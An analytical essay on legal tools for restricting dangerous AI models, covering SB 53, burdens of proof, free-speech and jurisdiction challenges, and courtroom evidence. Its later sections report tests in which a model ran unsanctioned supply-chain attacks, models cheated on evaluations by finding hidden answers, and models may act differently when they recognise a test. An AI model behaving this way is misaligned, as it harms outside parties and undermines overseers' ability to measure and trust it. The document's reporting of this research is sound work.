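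That newer California law, SB 53, took effect after Newsom signed it in September 2025. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This definition governs what large developers must assess and disclose, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). They must publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it. A 2025 version of the bill made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down but, unlike SB 1047, did not require them to have that ability, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

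Under SB 53, the state can show that a developer broke its own plan, which is easier than proving that a model is dangerous. For example, if the plan promises to delay any model that passes a certain test of hacking ability and the developer releases one anyway, the state can compare the promise with the release. The weakness is that the developer writes the plan and can weaken it later, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

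A similar bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, *The Frontier Act* (2026), borrows SB 53's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" and covers disclosure, audits and incident reports.

### Approval before release

All these laws let a developer release a model until someone objects. Under approval regulation, the developer must first get permission by proving that its product is safe enough. American drug companies, for example, must show the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before they can sell it.

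In 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, proposed a model bill that combined the two approaches. The bill would have created a federal agency to license the most powerful systems and given the government emergency powers to halt dangerous ones. Developers would have had to prove their systems safe to get a licence, and the emergency powers would have covered dangers that appeared later.

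A stricter proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version would pause the development of advanced systems until a new federal department had enough staff and had set safety rules. During the pause, developers couldn't train covered systems or deploy unreleased ones. Nobody would have to show that any particular model was dangerous, because Congress would have made the prediction for all of them. As of November, neither chamber had passed it. By contrast, the Trump administration has issued an executive order that rules out mandatory licensing before release.

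The burden of proof matters more when the standard of proof is higher. Suppose an official thinks there is a 60% chance that a model is too dangerous to release. Under a preponderance standard, the state wins whether it must prove danger or the developer must prove safety. If the law requires clear and convincing evidence, again taken as 75%, neither side can meet the standard, so whichever side has the burden loses.

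Approval regulation also keeps a drug off the market during the review, whereas a model that the state is trying to suspend usually stays available until a judge rules. A slow agency therefore harms a developer much more under approval regulation.

### How likely is likely enough?

Legislators who choose among these laws are partly choosing which mistake they would rather make. If *R* is the cost of a wrongful restriction, *A* the cost of wrongly allowing a dangerous model and *p* the probability of danger, the earlier formula favours restriction when

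*p* > *R* / (*R* + *A*).

If wrongly restricting a model and wrongly allowing it are equally bad, the probability of harm needed to justify restriction is 50%, which matches the preponderance standard. If wrongly allowing the model is nine times worse, the threshold is 10%, below any civil standard. Colorado's red-flag law avoids this mismatch by requiring proof of a "significant" risk, and SB 1047 by requiring proof of an "unreasonable" risk, instead of proof that the harm will occur.

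The definition of risk then has to fit the standard of proof. Suppose a statute calls a 10% chance of disaster significant, and the risk is zero if the state's evidence is wrong. On a preponderance, the state could win when the overall chance of disaster was barely above

0.50 × 0.10 = 5%,

half of what the rule requires. To keep the overall chance at 10% or more, the statute would have to define a significant risk as 20%. If it required clear and convincing evidence, it could use a definition of about 13%, since 0.75 × 0.133 is roughly 10%.

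The rule also assumes that the order works. If an order would prevent only a fraction *e* of the harm, the threshold becomes

*R* / (*R* + *eA*).

When *A* is nine times *R*, the threshold rises from 10% to about 18% if the order is only half effective. An order that attackers can easily get around needs stronger evidence of danger, even though the danger is no smaller.

### A hearing for the water-utility model

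Suppose a state adapts Colorado's red-flag law to AI models and defines a significant risk as at least a 13% chance that a model will enable a major attack on a utility within a year.

| Stage | What the attorney general must prove | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day order | Significant risk in the near future, by a preponderance | Preserve its test records |
| Full hearing | Significant risk, by clear and convincing evidence | Hand over the records and let outside testers use the model |
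| Final order | Nothing further until she asks to renew it | Obey the order |
| Early termination | Nothing | Prove that the significant risk has gone, by clear and convincing evidence |

With the release three weeks away, the attorney general may not need the 14-day order. The judge could hold a full hearing in the second week and rule before anyone can use the model. Suppose instead that the developer moves the release up to tomorrow. The attorney general files sworn statements from the testers. The judge thinks there is a 60% chance that the testers are right about the risk, and issues the order.

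Judges in red-flag cases act without hearing from the respondent partly because a warning might prompt him to hide his guns or use them. An AI developer has lawyers who can join a call the same day, so a judge should normally hear from them first, unless the developer might publish the model's weights as soon as it learned of the case.

A short order costs less than a long one, but it also prevents less. If a needless suspension costs $100 million every two weeks, or $2.6 billion a year, and the disaster would cost $23.4 billion, the threshold is 10% for a year-long order and about 0.4% for a two-week order. But if the chance of disaster is a steady 10% a year, the chance in any two weeks is also about 0.4%. The short order is therefore no easier to justify than the long one unless the danger is concentrated in those two weeks or the judge expects to learn a lot before they end, both of which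 are plausible when a release is planned for tomorrow.

At the full hearing, the developer demonstrates its repaired safeguards and the testers try to get past them. If the testers mostly fail and the judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the risk is significant, the attorney general loses. She also loses at 70%, which may trouble people who think the threat to the water supply should decide the matter. If the testers succeed again and the judge puts the chance at 80%, the attorney general wins and the judge must choose a remedy. Nevada's red-flag law requires proof that less restrictive measures have failed. Under a similar rule, the judge would have to consider blocking the model's intrusion capability before suspending the whole model.

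A final order under Colorado's red-flag gun law lasts 364 days. In that time, a developer could replace a model or rivals could match it, so a 90-day order would suit software better. To renew it, the attorney general would have to prove the danger again with tests of the model's current version.

Four months into a year-long order, the developer installs a new safeguard and asks the judge to end the restriction early. The judge puts the chance of a significant risk at 40%. Under Colorado's rule, the developer must bring that down to 25%, so the model stays suspended. Under Illinois's rule, the developer needs only a preponderance of the evidence, so the order ends. The Illinois rule seems better for a hosted model because testers can attack the new safeguard thousands of times in a week, whereas courts have no comparable way to test whether a gun owner is still dangerous.

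### Should the developer have to prove safety?

The developer built the model, has the records and can run tests more cheaply than anyone else. If it must prove safety, it has a reason to investigate dangers it might otherwise prefer not to know about. The error-cost rule also supports putting the burden of proof on the developer when a disaster would be far worse than a lost product, because the model is then restricted in doubtful cases.

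But most models may be safe, and their developers may be unable to prove it. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that developers want to release 100 models, of which five are dangerous. If the developers have the burden of proof, assume that none of the dangerous models gets through, but that 35 of the 95 safe ones are also held back. The cost of these mistakes is 35*R*. If the state has the burden, assume that it stops two of the dangerous models and wrongly stops one safe one. The cost is then 3*A* + *R*. Putting the burden on developers is cheaper when

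3*A* + *R* > 35*R*,

which means that *A* must be more than about 11 times *R*. That seems plausible for a model that could help someone attack a city's water supply, and unlikely for one that only writes advertisements. So a burden on developers makes more sense for a narrow group of dangerous capabilities than for every large model.

Start-ups would also find it harder than big companies to afford proving safety. Critics of SB 1047 feared that big companies would absorb the bill's costs while start-ups couldn't, and a full burden of proof would cost considerably more. An agency could delay a company it disliked simply by asking for another test. Thierer's worry about foreign competition also applies, since a Chinese developer wouldn't have to wait for American approval.

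A legislature could split the burdens between the developer and the state. The developer would have to produce its test records and give outside testers access before release, and the state would have to persuade a judge that the risk was significant. If the developer withheld records or blocked the tests, the judge could assume that the missing evidence was unfavourable. If the judge found the model dangerous after a full hearing, the developer would have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that its repairs worked. This would give the attorney general the information she needs in the water-utility case without requiring every developer to prove that its model will never hurt anyone.

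## Would such an order survive free-speech and jurisdictional challenges?

A state that can prove a model is dangerous may still lose in court, because the developer can argue that the order violates the First Amendment by suppressing speech, or that one state has no authority over work done in another. Each argument is stronger against some orders than others. A halt to training, for example, is probably the easiest restriction to defend as a rule about conduct rather than speech, but it is the hardest for a single state to impose on the whole country.

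### Why software raises a speech question

A judge who takes a man's rifle may violate his right to have it, but doesn't restrict his speech. It is less clear whether restricting an AI model restricts speech, because engineers write and discuss the algorithms that train it, developers can publish its weights much as they would a document, and customers use it largely to produce text.

American courts first faced the problem with encryption. In the 1990s, exporters needed a government licence to send encryption software abroad. Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish and teach Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a federal trial judge and then the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, treated his source code as speech. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read. According to *Governing AI R&D*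 (Mark and Scher, 2025), the appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the version that a machine runs. The case ended before the U.S. Supreme Court could rule, so it isn't binding precedent.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court agreed that source code is protected, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it told judges to consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) concerned a program Eric Corley had posted that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The court accepted that code can be both expressive and functional, but it upheld an order against posting the program because the law targeted the program's function.

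The same distinction would help the attorney general in the water-utility case if she wants to stop the model because it can break into control systems, and not because of something it says, such as criticism of the governor. Cases in between are harder. A model that writes attack code for a customer, for example, has produced text that somebody still has to run. An attack that an AI agent carries out itself is much easier to treat as conduct.

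Governments have usually won the later software cases. Mark and Scher cite rulings that upheld both restrictions on files for making untraceable "ghost guns" and an indictment for exporting software that simulates a nuclear reactor. Some of the judges avoided deciding whether the software was speech because they thought the government had a good enough reason to restrict it either way.

### Stopping publication of the hydrogen-bomb article

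A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech in advance, and American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Lawyers often treat that wording as the test, although only one other justice joined his opinion.

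The government met the burden of justifying an order to stop a publication in advance once, in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). A federal trial judge in Wisconsin stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article called "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". He reasoned that free speech has no value to people killed in a nuclear war.

The judge thought only that the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, which falls well short of "surely". He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously violate its rights, while wrongly letting it publish could contribute to a nuclear war. This comparison resembles the error-cost formula and has the same weakness when the feared disaster is enormous.

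*Progressive* is weak authority for restricting AI. It is one trial judge's temporary order, which binds no other court. No higher court reviewed it, because the government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing the information. The judge could rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which makes some nuclear research secret from the moment someone creates it. No similar statute covers AI research.

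The evidence was different too. Everyone knew what a hydrogen bomb does, whereas Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI. The Hugging Face intrusion has since shown that AI agents can attack a real company, but it falls far short of irreparable damage to the nation.

If Stewart's test applied to the water-utility model, the attorney general would almost certainly lose, because the test requires near certainty and she can show only a 60% chance that the risk is 10%. The outcome therefore depends largely on whether a court thinks restricting a model restricts speech at all.

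### Research, licences and injunctions

Mark works at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative and Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two organisations concerned with AI risk. They support restricting dangerous models and wanted to know which restrictions would survive in court.

They consider secrecy rules for AI research the most exposed. A paper that explains a new training method is ordinary scientific speech, so an order against publishing it would be a prior restraint of the kind the Supreme Court rejected in 1971. A licensing scheme for models is safer, in their view, even if models count as speech. Courts have allowed officials to require permission for speech in advance if the scheme has:

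- clear standards for granting or refusing permission;
- prompt decisions;
- review by a judge; and
- a rule that the government must justify a refusal.

The approval regulation that Mark and Scher describe conflicts with the last of these because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. If releasing a model is speech, a legislature may be unable to place the burden there, though it could probably require the developer to produce its test records.

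Courts don't require the four safeguards if a rule is content-neutral, meaning that it doesn't depend on the subject or viewpoint of the speech. A content-neutral rule has to satisfy only intermediate scrutiny, so it must be substantially related to an important government interest. A content-based rule has to satisfy strict scrutiny, so it must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Mark and Scher expect a licensing law for AI to contain both kinds of rules.

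The attorney general, however, wants an injunction against one model rather than a licensing scheme, and the Supreme Court has called injunctions against speech "classic examples" of prior restraint. A red-flag order for AI could therefore face a harsher test than a licensing law, unless the judge accepts that the order is aimed at the model's abilities. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a dispute over protests outside an abortion clinic, the Court held that a content-neutral injunction must burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant government interest. A judge could plausibly conclude that a narrow enough order to protect a water supply meets that standard.

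### Training, weights and hosted access

An order against training seems the easiest to defend. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write them, read them and teach them to each other. But an order to stop a training run would only bar the engineers from running the code on the model in question, and they could still publish and discuss every line of it.

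The developer xAI disagrees, and argued in a 2026 lawsuit that developing a model is an "expressive act", according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*. The argument has some merit, because a developer chooses the data and instructions that shape what its model will say. It is strong when a state dislikes those choices. It is weaker when the state is worried about a model's ability to break into computers, because the state would object to that ability whatever opinions, if any, the model expressed.

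An order against training could still fail because it is too broad, especially if it is as broad as Florida's request to cover every OpenAI model. Mark and Scher warn that if the First Amendment protects AI, an outright moratorium comes dangerously close to a classic prior restraint.

The release of weights is a harder case. Mark and Scher doubt that the First Amendment protects weights, because weights instruct a machine and nobody uses them to explain an idea. But nobody can read the numbers in a digital music file either, and a court would surely protect the song, so that can't be the whole answer. A better distinction may be that somebody chose what the song says, whereas weights can produce countless answers that nobody has chosen yet. However, researchers share weights to study them, which looks more like what Bernstein did with Snuffle.

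If a developer plans to publish dangerous weights tomorrow, the loss of control is immediate and irreparable, which satisfies part of Stewart's test. The state still has to show that someone will use the weights to cause a disaster.

Mark and Scher infer from *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that speculative future harm can be a compelling reason to restrict a model's release. They also infer that biological weapons would make a better case for restriction than loss of control. In *Holder*, the Supreme Court let the government forbid a human-rights group from training two designated terrorist organisations in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that either was about to attack the United States. The comparison is limited because that group wanted to work directly with known terrorists, while a developer that publishes weights offers them to everyone, including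 many people with good uses for them.

Restricting hosted access raises the clearest speech claim, because customers use the model to write and to learn. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's text as the speech of the person using it, even if courts never treat the model as a speaker. The Supreme Court has also recognised a right to receive speech, including foreign propaganda. Suspending the water-utility model would prevent students from using it to write essays as well as attackers from using it to write code.

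The obvious remedy is to block only the intrusion capability. But the developer would then have to filter requests by subject, so a court might call the order content-based and apply strict scrutiny, which a broader order might avoid. The narrower order would probably still be the safer choice, because narrow orders are more likely to survive strict scrutiny and clean water is clearly a compelling interest.

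An exception for public information would narrow such an order further. For example, in the text of the FRONTIER Act published by the U.S. House of Representatives, the definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information in a model's answers if people can already get it in much the same form elsewhere.

### Cutting off one user

The closest thing so far to a red-flag order for AI restricted a person's access to a model. In April 2026, a woman suing as Jane Doe asked a San Francisco court to keep her former boyfriend off ChatGPT. *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), by her lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that he had cured sleep apnoea and helped turn him against her. ChatGPT generated dozens of fake psychological reports about her, which he sent to her family, friends and colleagues. He also used it to encode a death threat.

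According to the application, OpenAI had plenty of warning. In August 2025 its safety system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, and the company closed it. It rejected his appeal, but reversed that decision the next day and apologised for the inconvenience. In November, Doe reported him as her stalker. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", but she heard nothing more.

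Police arrested him in January on four felony counts, involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him incompetent to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. On 8 April, a court dismissed the charges and ordered his release because the state had taken too long to move him from jail to the facility. Doe sued the next day.

She asked the judge to make OpenAI:

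- keep the man off all its products, including through new accounts;
- tell her if he tried to use ChatGPT;
- warn the police and other possible victims if it had reason to think he was a threat; and
- preserve his chat logs and give them to her.

On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). At the hearing, the court was to decide whether to issue a longer injunction.

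Doe relied mainly on negligence and on California's sliding scale, under which strong evidence of harm can make up for a weaker legal case, so she didn't need a special statute. The order also placed almost no burden on OpenAI, because the company had already suspended the account when her lawyers contacted it. A judge would have a harder decision if a developer stood to lose its main product.

The ChatGPT user, who had the most to lose, was not at the hearing. The law professor Eugene Volokh sent a research assistant and described the hearing in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (2026). As he understood it, the court did not discuss the user's First Amendment rights. OpenAI's lawyers did raise them, citing *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that kept registered sex offenders off social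 media. They argued that barring someone from ChatGPT for every purpose was too broad.

Volokh agreed that the procedure raised serious First Amendment concerns. OpenAI is free to close an account, but when a court orders the closure, the government is restricting the user's speech through a private company. He asked whether a court could similarly order Gmail to cut off someone who had misused an email account. He acknowledged that the state can limit the speech of people it has jailed or civilly committed, and thought an emergency order might be justifiable if a court had found that the person had committed a crime and was seriously ill. He was troubled by a restriction imposed in a separate case in which the user had no chance to be heard.

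The application cites a conversation titled "Fetal suffocation calculation" as an example of ChatGPT advising on violent plans. Volokh read the exhibits and guessed that the conversation was really about the man's theory that sleep apnoea in pregnant women deprives the foetus of oxygen. If so, a lawyer acting for him could have quickly corrected the mistake.

Under Colorado's red-flag law, the user would have had a lawyer and a full hearing within 14 days. In this case he was not a party, and the order ran for 23 days. A legislature could fix this by making the user a respondent, but it couldn't do the same for the millions of people who would lose access if a judge suspended a whole model. They would have to rely on the developer to represent their interests, and OpenAI had little reason to argue hard for an alleged stalker's access.

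### What became of xAI's challenge to Colorado

Developers have begun to raise free-speech claims against state AI laws, but the best-known case tested very little. Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" when businesses use AI in decisions such as hiring and lending. In April 2026, before the law took effect, xAI sued the state's attorney general, Phil Weiser.

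*xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (Cahill, 2026) describes xAI's four constitutional arguments against the law. The company claimed that the law would force it to change the training and answers of its model, Grok, to suit Colorado's views. It also argued that the law was vague, treated some kinds of discrimination more favourably than others, and regulated work done entirely outside the state.

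The U.S. Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. Three days later, a magistrate judge approved an agreement that Colorado would not enforce the law until at least 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). The court had no request to rule on yet, because xAI had agreed to file a new one once the state had settled its rules.

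In May, Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, which passed the House 57–6 and the Senate 34–1, according to LawFuel. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* says the new law dropped many of the provisions xAI had attacked and might make some or all of its claims moot. No judge had decided whether training a model is speech.

xAI did less well in Minnesota, where in July it challenged a ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude images. A federal judge refused to block the ban in September, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. xAI has appealed. The judge also found "without hesitation" that the balance of hardships favoured the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.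 That suggests a speech claim won't always make judges overlook harm to the public, although in this case the harm had already happened and didn't have to be predicted.

### Can one state stop development everywhere?

xAI has no offices in Colorado. It is a Nevada company with its headquarters in Palo Alto, so it argued that Colorado was trying to control what its engineers did in other states. The argument rests on the Commerce Clause, which lets Congress regulate trade between the states. Judges have long read it as also limiting what states can do to that trade, even when Congress has passed no law.

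The limit still leaves states room to pass laws that affect business elsewhere. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that such an effect alone does not make a state law invalid. It upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, though nearly all the farms were in other states. By the same reasoning, Florida could probably forbid a developer from offering Floridians a model that no outsider has tested, even if the developer responded by having outsiders test the models it offers everywhere.

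But California regulated pork sold in California. A Florida order to stop training a model in another state, before anyone has offered the model to a Floridian, has a much weaker connection to Florida. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Court held that a state may not punish a company to change its lawful conduct in other states. A developer could object on the same ground to an order that halts its research nationwide.

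A court also needs personal jurisdiction, meaning authority over the defendant. A company can face almost any claim in the state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. Elsewhere, the claim must arise from or relate to what the company does in that state. OpenAI offers ChatGPT to people in Florida and Iowa, so courts there can hear claims about how ChatGPT affected those users. It is less clear that offering ChatGPT there allows the same courts to decide whether OpenAI may train a different model in another state.

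Both problems are smaller in California. OpenAI and several of its main rivals are headquartered there, so the state's courts have authority over them, and much of the work happens inside the state. A court with authority over a company can generally order it to stop doing something elsewhere too. The suits by the nonprofits and by Rob Bonta are therefore stronger than Florida's on jurisdiction.

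The other states have some good replies. A model trained in California could attack a water utility in Iowa, and Iowa needn't wait for an attack before acting. A developer that chooses to sell nationwide can expect to be subject to the laws of every state. And the Commerce Clause limits are mainly meant to stop states from protecting local business, which a rule that treats local and out-of-state companies alike doesn't do. These points justify restricting what a developer offers in Iowa, but they don't fully explain why Iowa should decide whether people in Ohio get a model that Ohio is willing to allow.

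### Federal preemption

Congress could settle much of this by passing a law that overrides state rules (preemption), and it has tried several times. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a larger bill, and that a later attempt to attach preemption to a defence bill also failed.

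President Trump has tried to discourage state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, he set up a task force to challenge them in court and told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. Weiser threatened to sue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An executive order can't preempt state law by itself, which is presumably why the administration went to court over Colorado's.

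In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have blocked for three years state laws on how developers build models. States could still have regulated how people use AI. The bill would probably have invalidated a new state law allowing judges to halt training, but not one allowing them to cut off a dangerous user.

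The FRONTIER Act, which the two introduced in July, is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. According to PolicyRisk's summary, states could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws that don't single out developers.

Most of the 2026 lawsuits rely on general consumer protection and public nuisance laws, so they would probably survive, but the orders they seek might not. OpenAI could argue, for example, that the outside approval Florida wants amounts to an audit requirement. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), holding that a patient's lawsuit over a federally approved medical device would impose a state "requirement" that federal law forbade.

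In an emergency, the bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend or limit a model's development or deployment. The developer could then ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Only federal courts in Washington could review the result. This procedure would be the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so the government presumably couldn't use an export-control letter for that purpose again. Anthropic would have been much better off under this procedure than it was in June.

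Supporters of preemption want to avoid a patchwork of fifty different state laws. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, argued that a patchwork would help China overtake the United States, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation replied that state lawmakers have been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled. Forty attorneys general, including Weiser, opposed the ten-year moratorium.

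On 19 November, Trahan published a revised outline that would preempt weaker state laws and keep more protective ones. She had not released the text of that version by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. If Congress adopted it, a state could restrict dangerous models more than federal law does, though a developer could still object that the state was censoring speech.

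## Can a model's danger be proved at a hearing?

If the law allows the order the attorney general wants in the water-utility case and she gets a full hearing, she can probably prove what the model did in tests and what its developer knew about it. She will find it much harder to prove what the model will do once customers have it, because most of her evidence will concern a model without its safeguards, a simulated target, an earlier model or AI in general.

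| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | The model can do something dangerous under test conditions | Whether the released product would do it to a defended target |
| Safeguard tests | A particular method gets past the safeguards | How much harm that method makes possible, and whether others exist |
| Incident records | A model has already harmed or targeted real people | How often this happens, and whether the developer has fixed the cause |
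| The developer's risk reports | What the developer knew and how it rated the danger | Whether its safeguards reduce the danger enough |
| Executives' public warnings | The company's leaders take the danger seriously | Whether this particular model is dangerous |

### The GPT-6 Astra result

One of the most useful exhibits so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. In September 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked outsiders without being asked to.

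In the test described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), the model had to break into a named computer and retrieve a hidden file. In most scenarios it started with notes showing that earlier attempts had failed, and it had what looked like accidental internet access. Other AI models simulated the computers and people it dealt with. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which normally block such activity.

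In some runs, GPT-6 Astra tried a supply-chain attack, which means slipping malicious code into software the target relies on. It created fake identities and sent harmless contributions to a software project before sending a malicious one. It completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The true rates may be higher, since some runs ended while the model was still trying to create an account.

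A state could use this to prove, by a preponderance and probably by clear and convincing evidence, that the unfiltered model attacks outsiders more often than Sol does in these scenarios. But AISI designed the scenarios to provoke attacks, so 29.2% isn't the share of customers' tasks that would end in one. Small changes to the scenarios also made a large difference. In the ten that had provoked the most attacks in early testing, GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 26 of 50 runs. When AISI added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", that fell to 4 of 49. OpenAI could cite the drop, and the state the four runs in which the model disobeyed an explicit instruction.

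OpenAI could also submit its system card, the safety report it published with the model, as evidence. The card describes a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives the counts as 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. Both sets of results can be right, because Astra may behave better than Sol on ordinary coding and worse on a hard security problem when every permitted route has failed.

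To get from AISI's result to the released product, a judge would need two more numbers. One is the share of customers' tasks that resemble AISI's scenarios, and the other is how often the classifiers miss an attack. Suppose customers give the model 10 million tasks, one in 10,000 resembles the scenarios, and the classifiers miss 5% of attacks. The expected number of attacks that get through is

10,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.292 × 0.05 ≈ 15.

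At least one attack would then be almost certain, even though each task would almost certainly be harmless. If the classifiers miss only one attack in 1,000, the expected number of attacks falls to about 0.3, and the chance of at least one is roughly 25%. Only the first result would satisfy the preponderance standard. AISI measured neither of the missing numbers, and OpenAI is in the best position to estimate them. A judge couldn't find from the September result alone that the released product will probably attack anyone, but she would have a good reason to make OpenAI produce the missing data.

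Safeguard tests can help with the second number, though they are better at showing that a safeguard fails than that it works. One successful jailbreak proves that the safeguard can be bypassed, but the Fable 5 dispute showed that it doesn't prove how dangerous the bypass is. If testers find no jailbreak, the judge knows only that they didn't find one in the time they had. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so a developer that passed its tests in January might have failed them in March.

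### One model, three scores

A capability score can depend as much on the scoring rules as on the model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task the model has a 50% chance of completing. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it.

In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model the group had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) published three estimates, which differ only in how they treat the cheating.

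| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given, and beyond the range METR considers reliable |

If a statute restricted models with a time horizon above 50 hours, Sol would be legal under the usual scoring method and illegal under the other two, and each side's expert could defend a choice. A model that finds a hidden answer by exploiting a bug hasn't shown it can do the work, which matters if the law is concerned with models that automate research. But a criminal doesn't care whether a model follows the rules, and exploiting a bug is itself a kind of hacking. The right scoring rule therefore depends on which danger the legislature had in mind, and the statute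 should specify the rule before any case is brought.

METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol's abilities were not far beyond those of existing models, relying partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. The problem also affects other models. AISI reported in July that every model it had checked for cheating had attempted it.

### When a model notices the test

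Evaluation awareness means that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is testing it. A model can recognize a test because its training text includes many descriptions of AI tests, and because simulated companies often have details that don't add up. It might then behave better than usual, as a driver does near a police car, or worse, because it concludes that nobody can get hurt.

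OpenAI could argue that GPT-6 Astra attacked because it believed its surroundings were not real. The model often reasoned about whether they were real, and sometimes said it was attacking because they were not. Souly and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the attacks. But the model also attacked targets that it had earlier described as probably real. In one run, it miscounted a file's 64-character fingerprint as having 63 characters and decided that the fingerprint was fake. A model that can mistake a real company for a simulation is dangerous in a different way, which weakens OpenAI's argument.

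The opposite error, in which a dangerous model behaves well because it has detected the test, would hurt the state's case. Researchers have begun to check for it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four models from Anthropic and OpenAI act as research assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. They examined whether the models sabotaged safety research and whether the models could tell a test from real use.

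Some invented numbers show how much this can weaken a clean result. A judge starts with a 30% chance that a model is dangerous. A dangerous model misbehaves in 80% of the tests it doesn't recognise, and a safe model never misbehaves. If the dangerous model never recognises a test, a clean result lowers the judge's estimate to

(0.30 × 0.20) / (0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70) ≈ 8%.

If it recognises three-quarters of the tests and behaves in all of those, it passes 80% of the time, and the same clean result lowers the estimate only to

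(0.30 × 0.80) / (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70) ≈ 26%.

METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI could also catch worse tendencies. Similarly, it would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to hide it. A court would have trouble with this reasoning, though it may be sound science, because a developer could not win its case if bad behaviour proved danger and good behaviour was suspicious. To discount good behaviour, the state should therefore have to produce some evidence that the model recognised the particular test.

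### From a test score to real harm

On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra and a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a simulated company network that AISI had built to be hard to attack. Both succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that a successful attack typically cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

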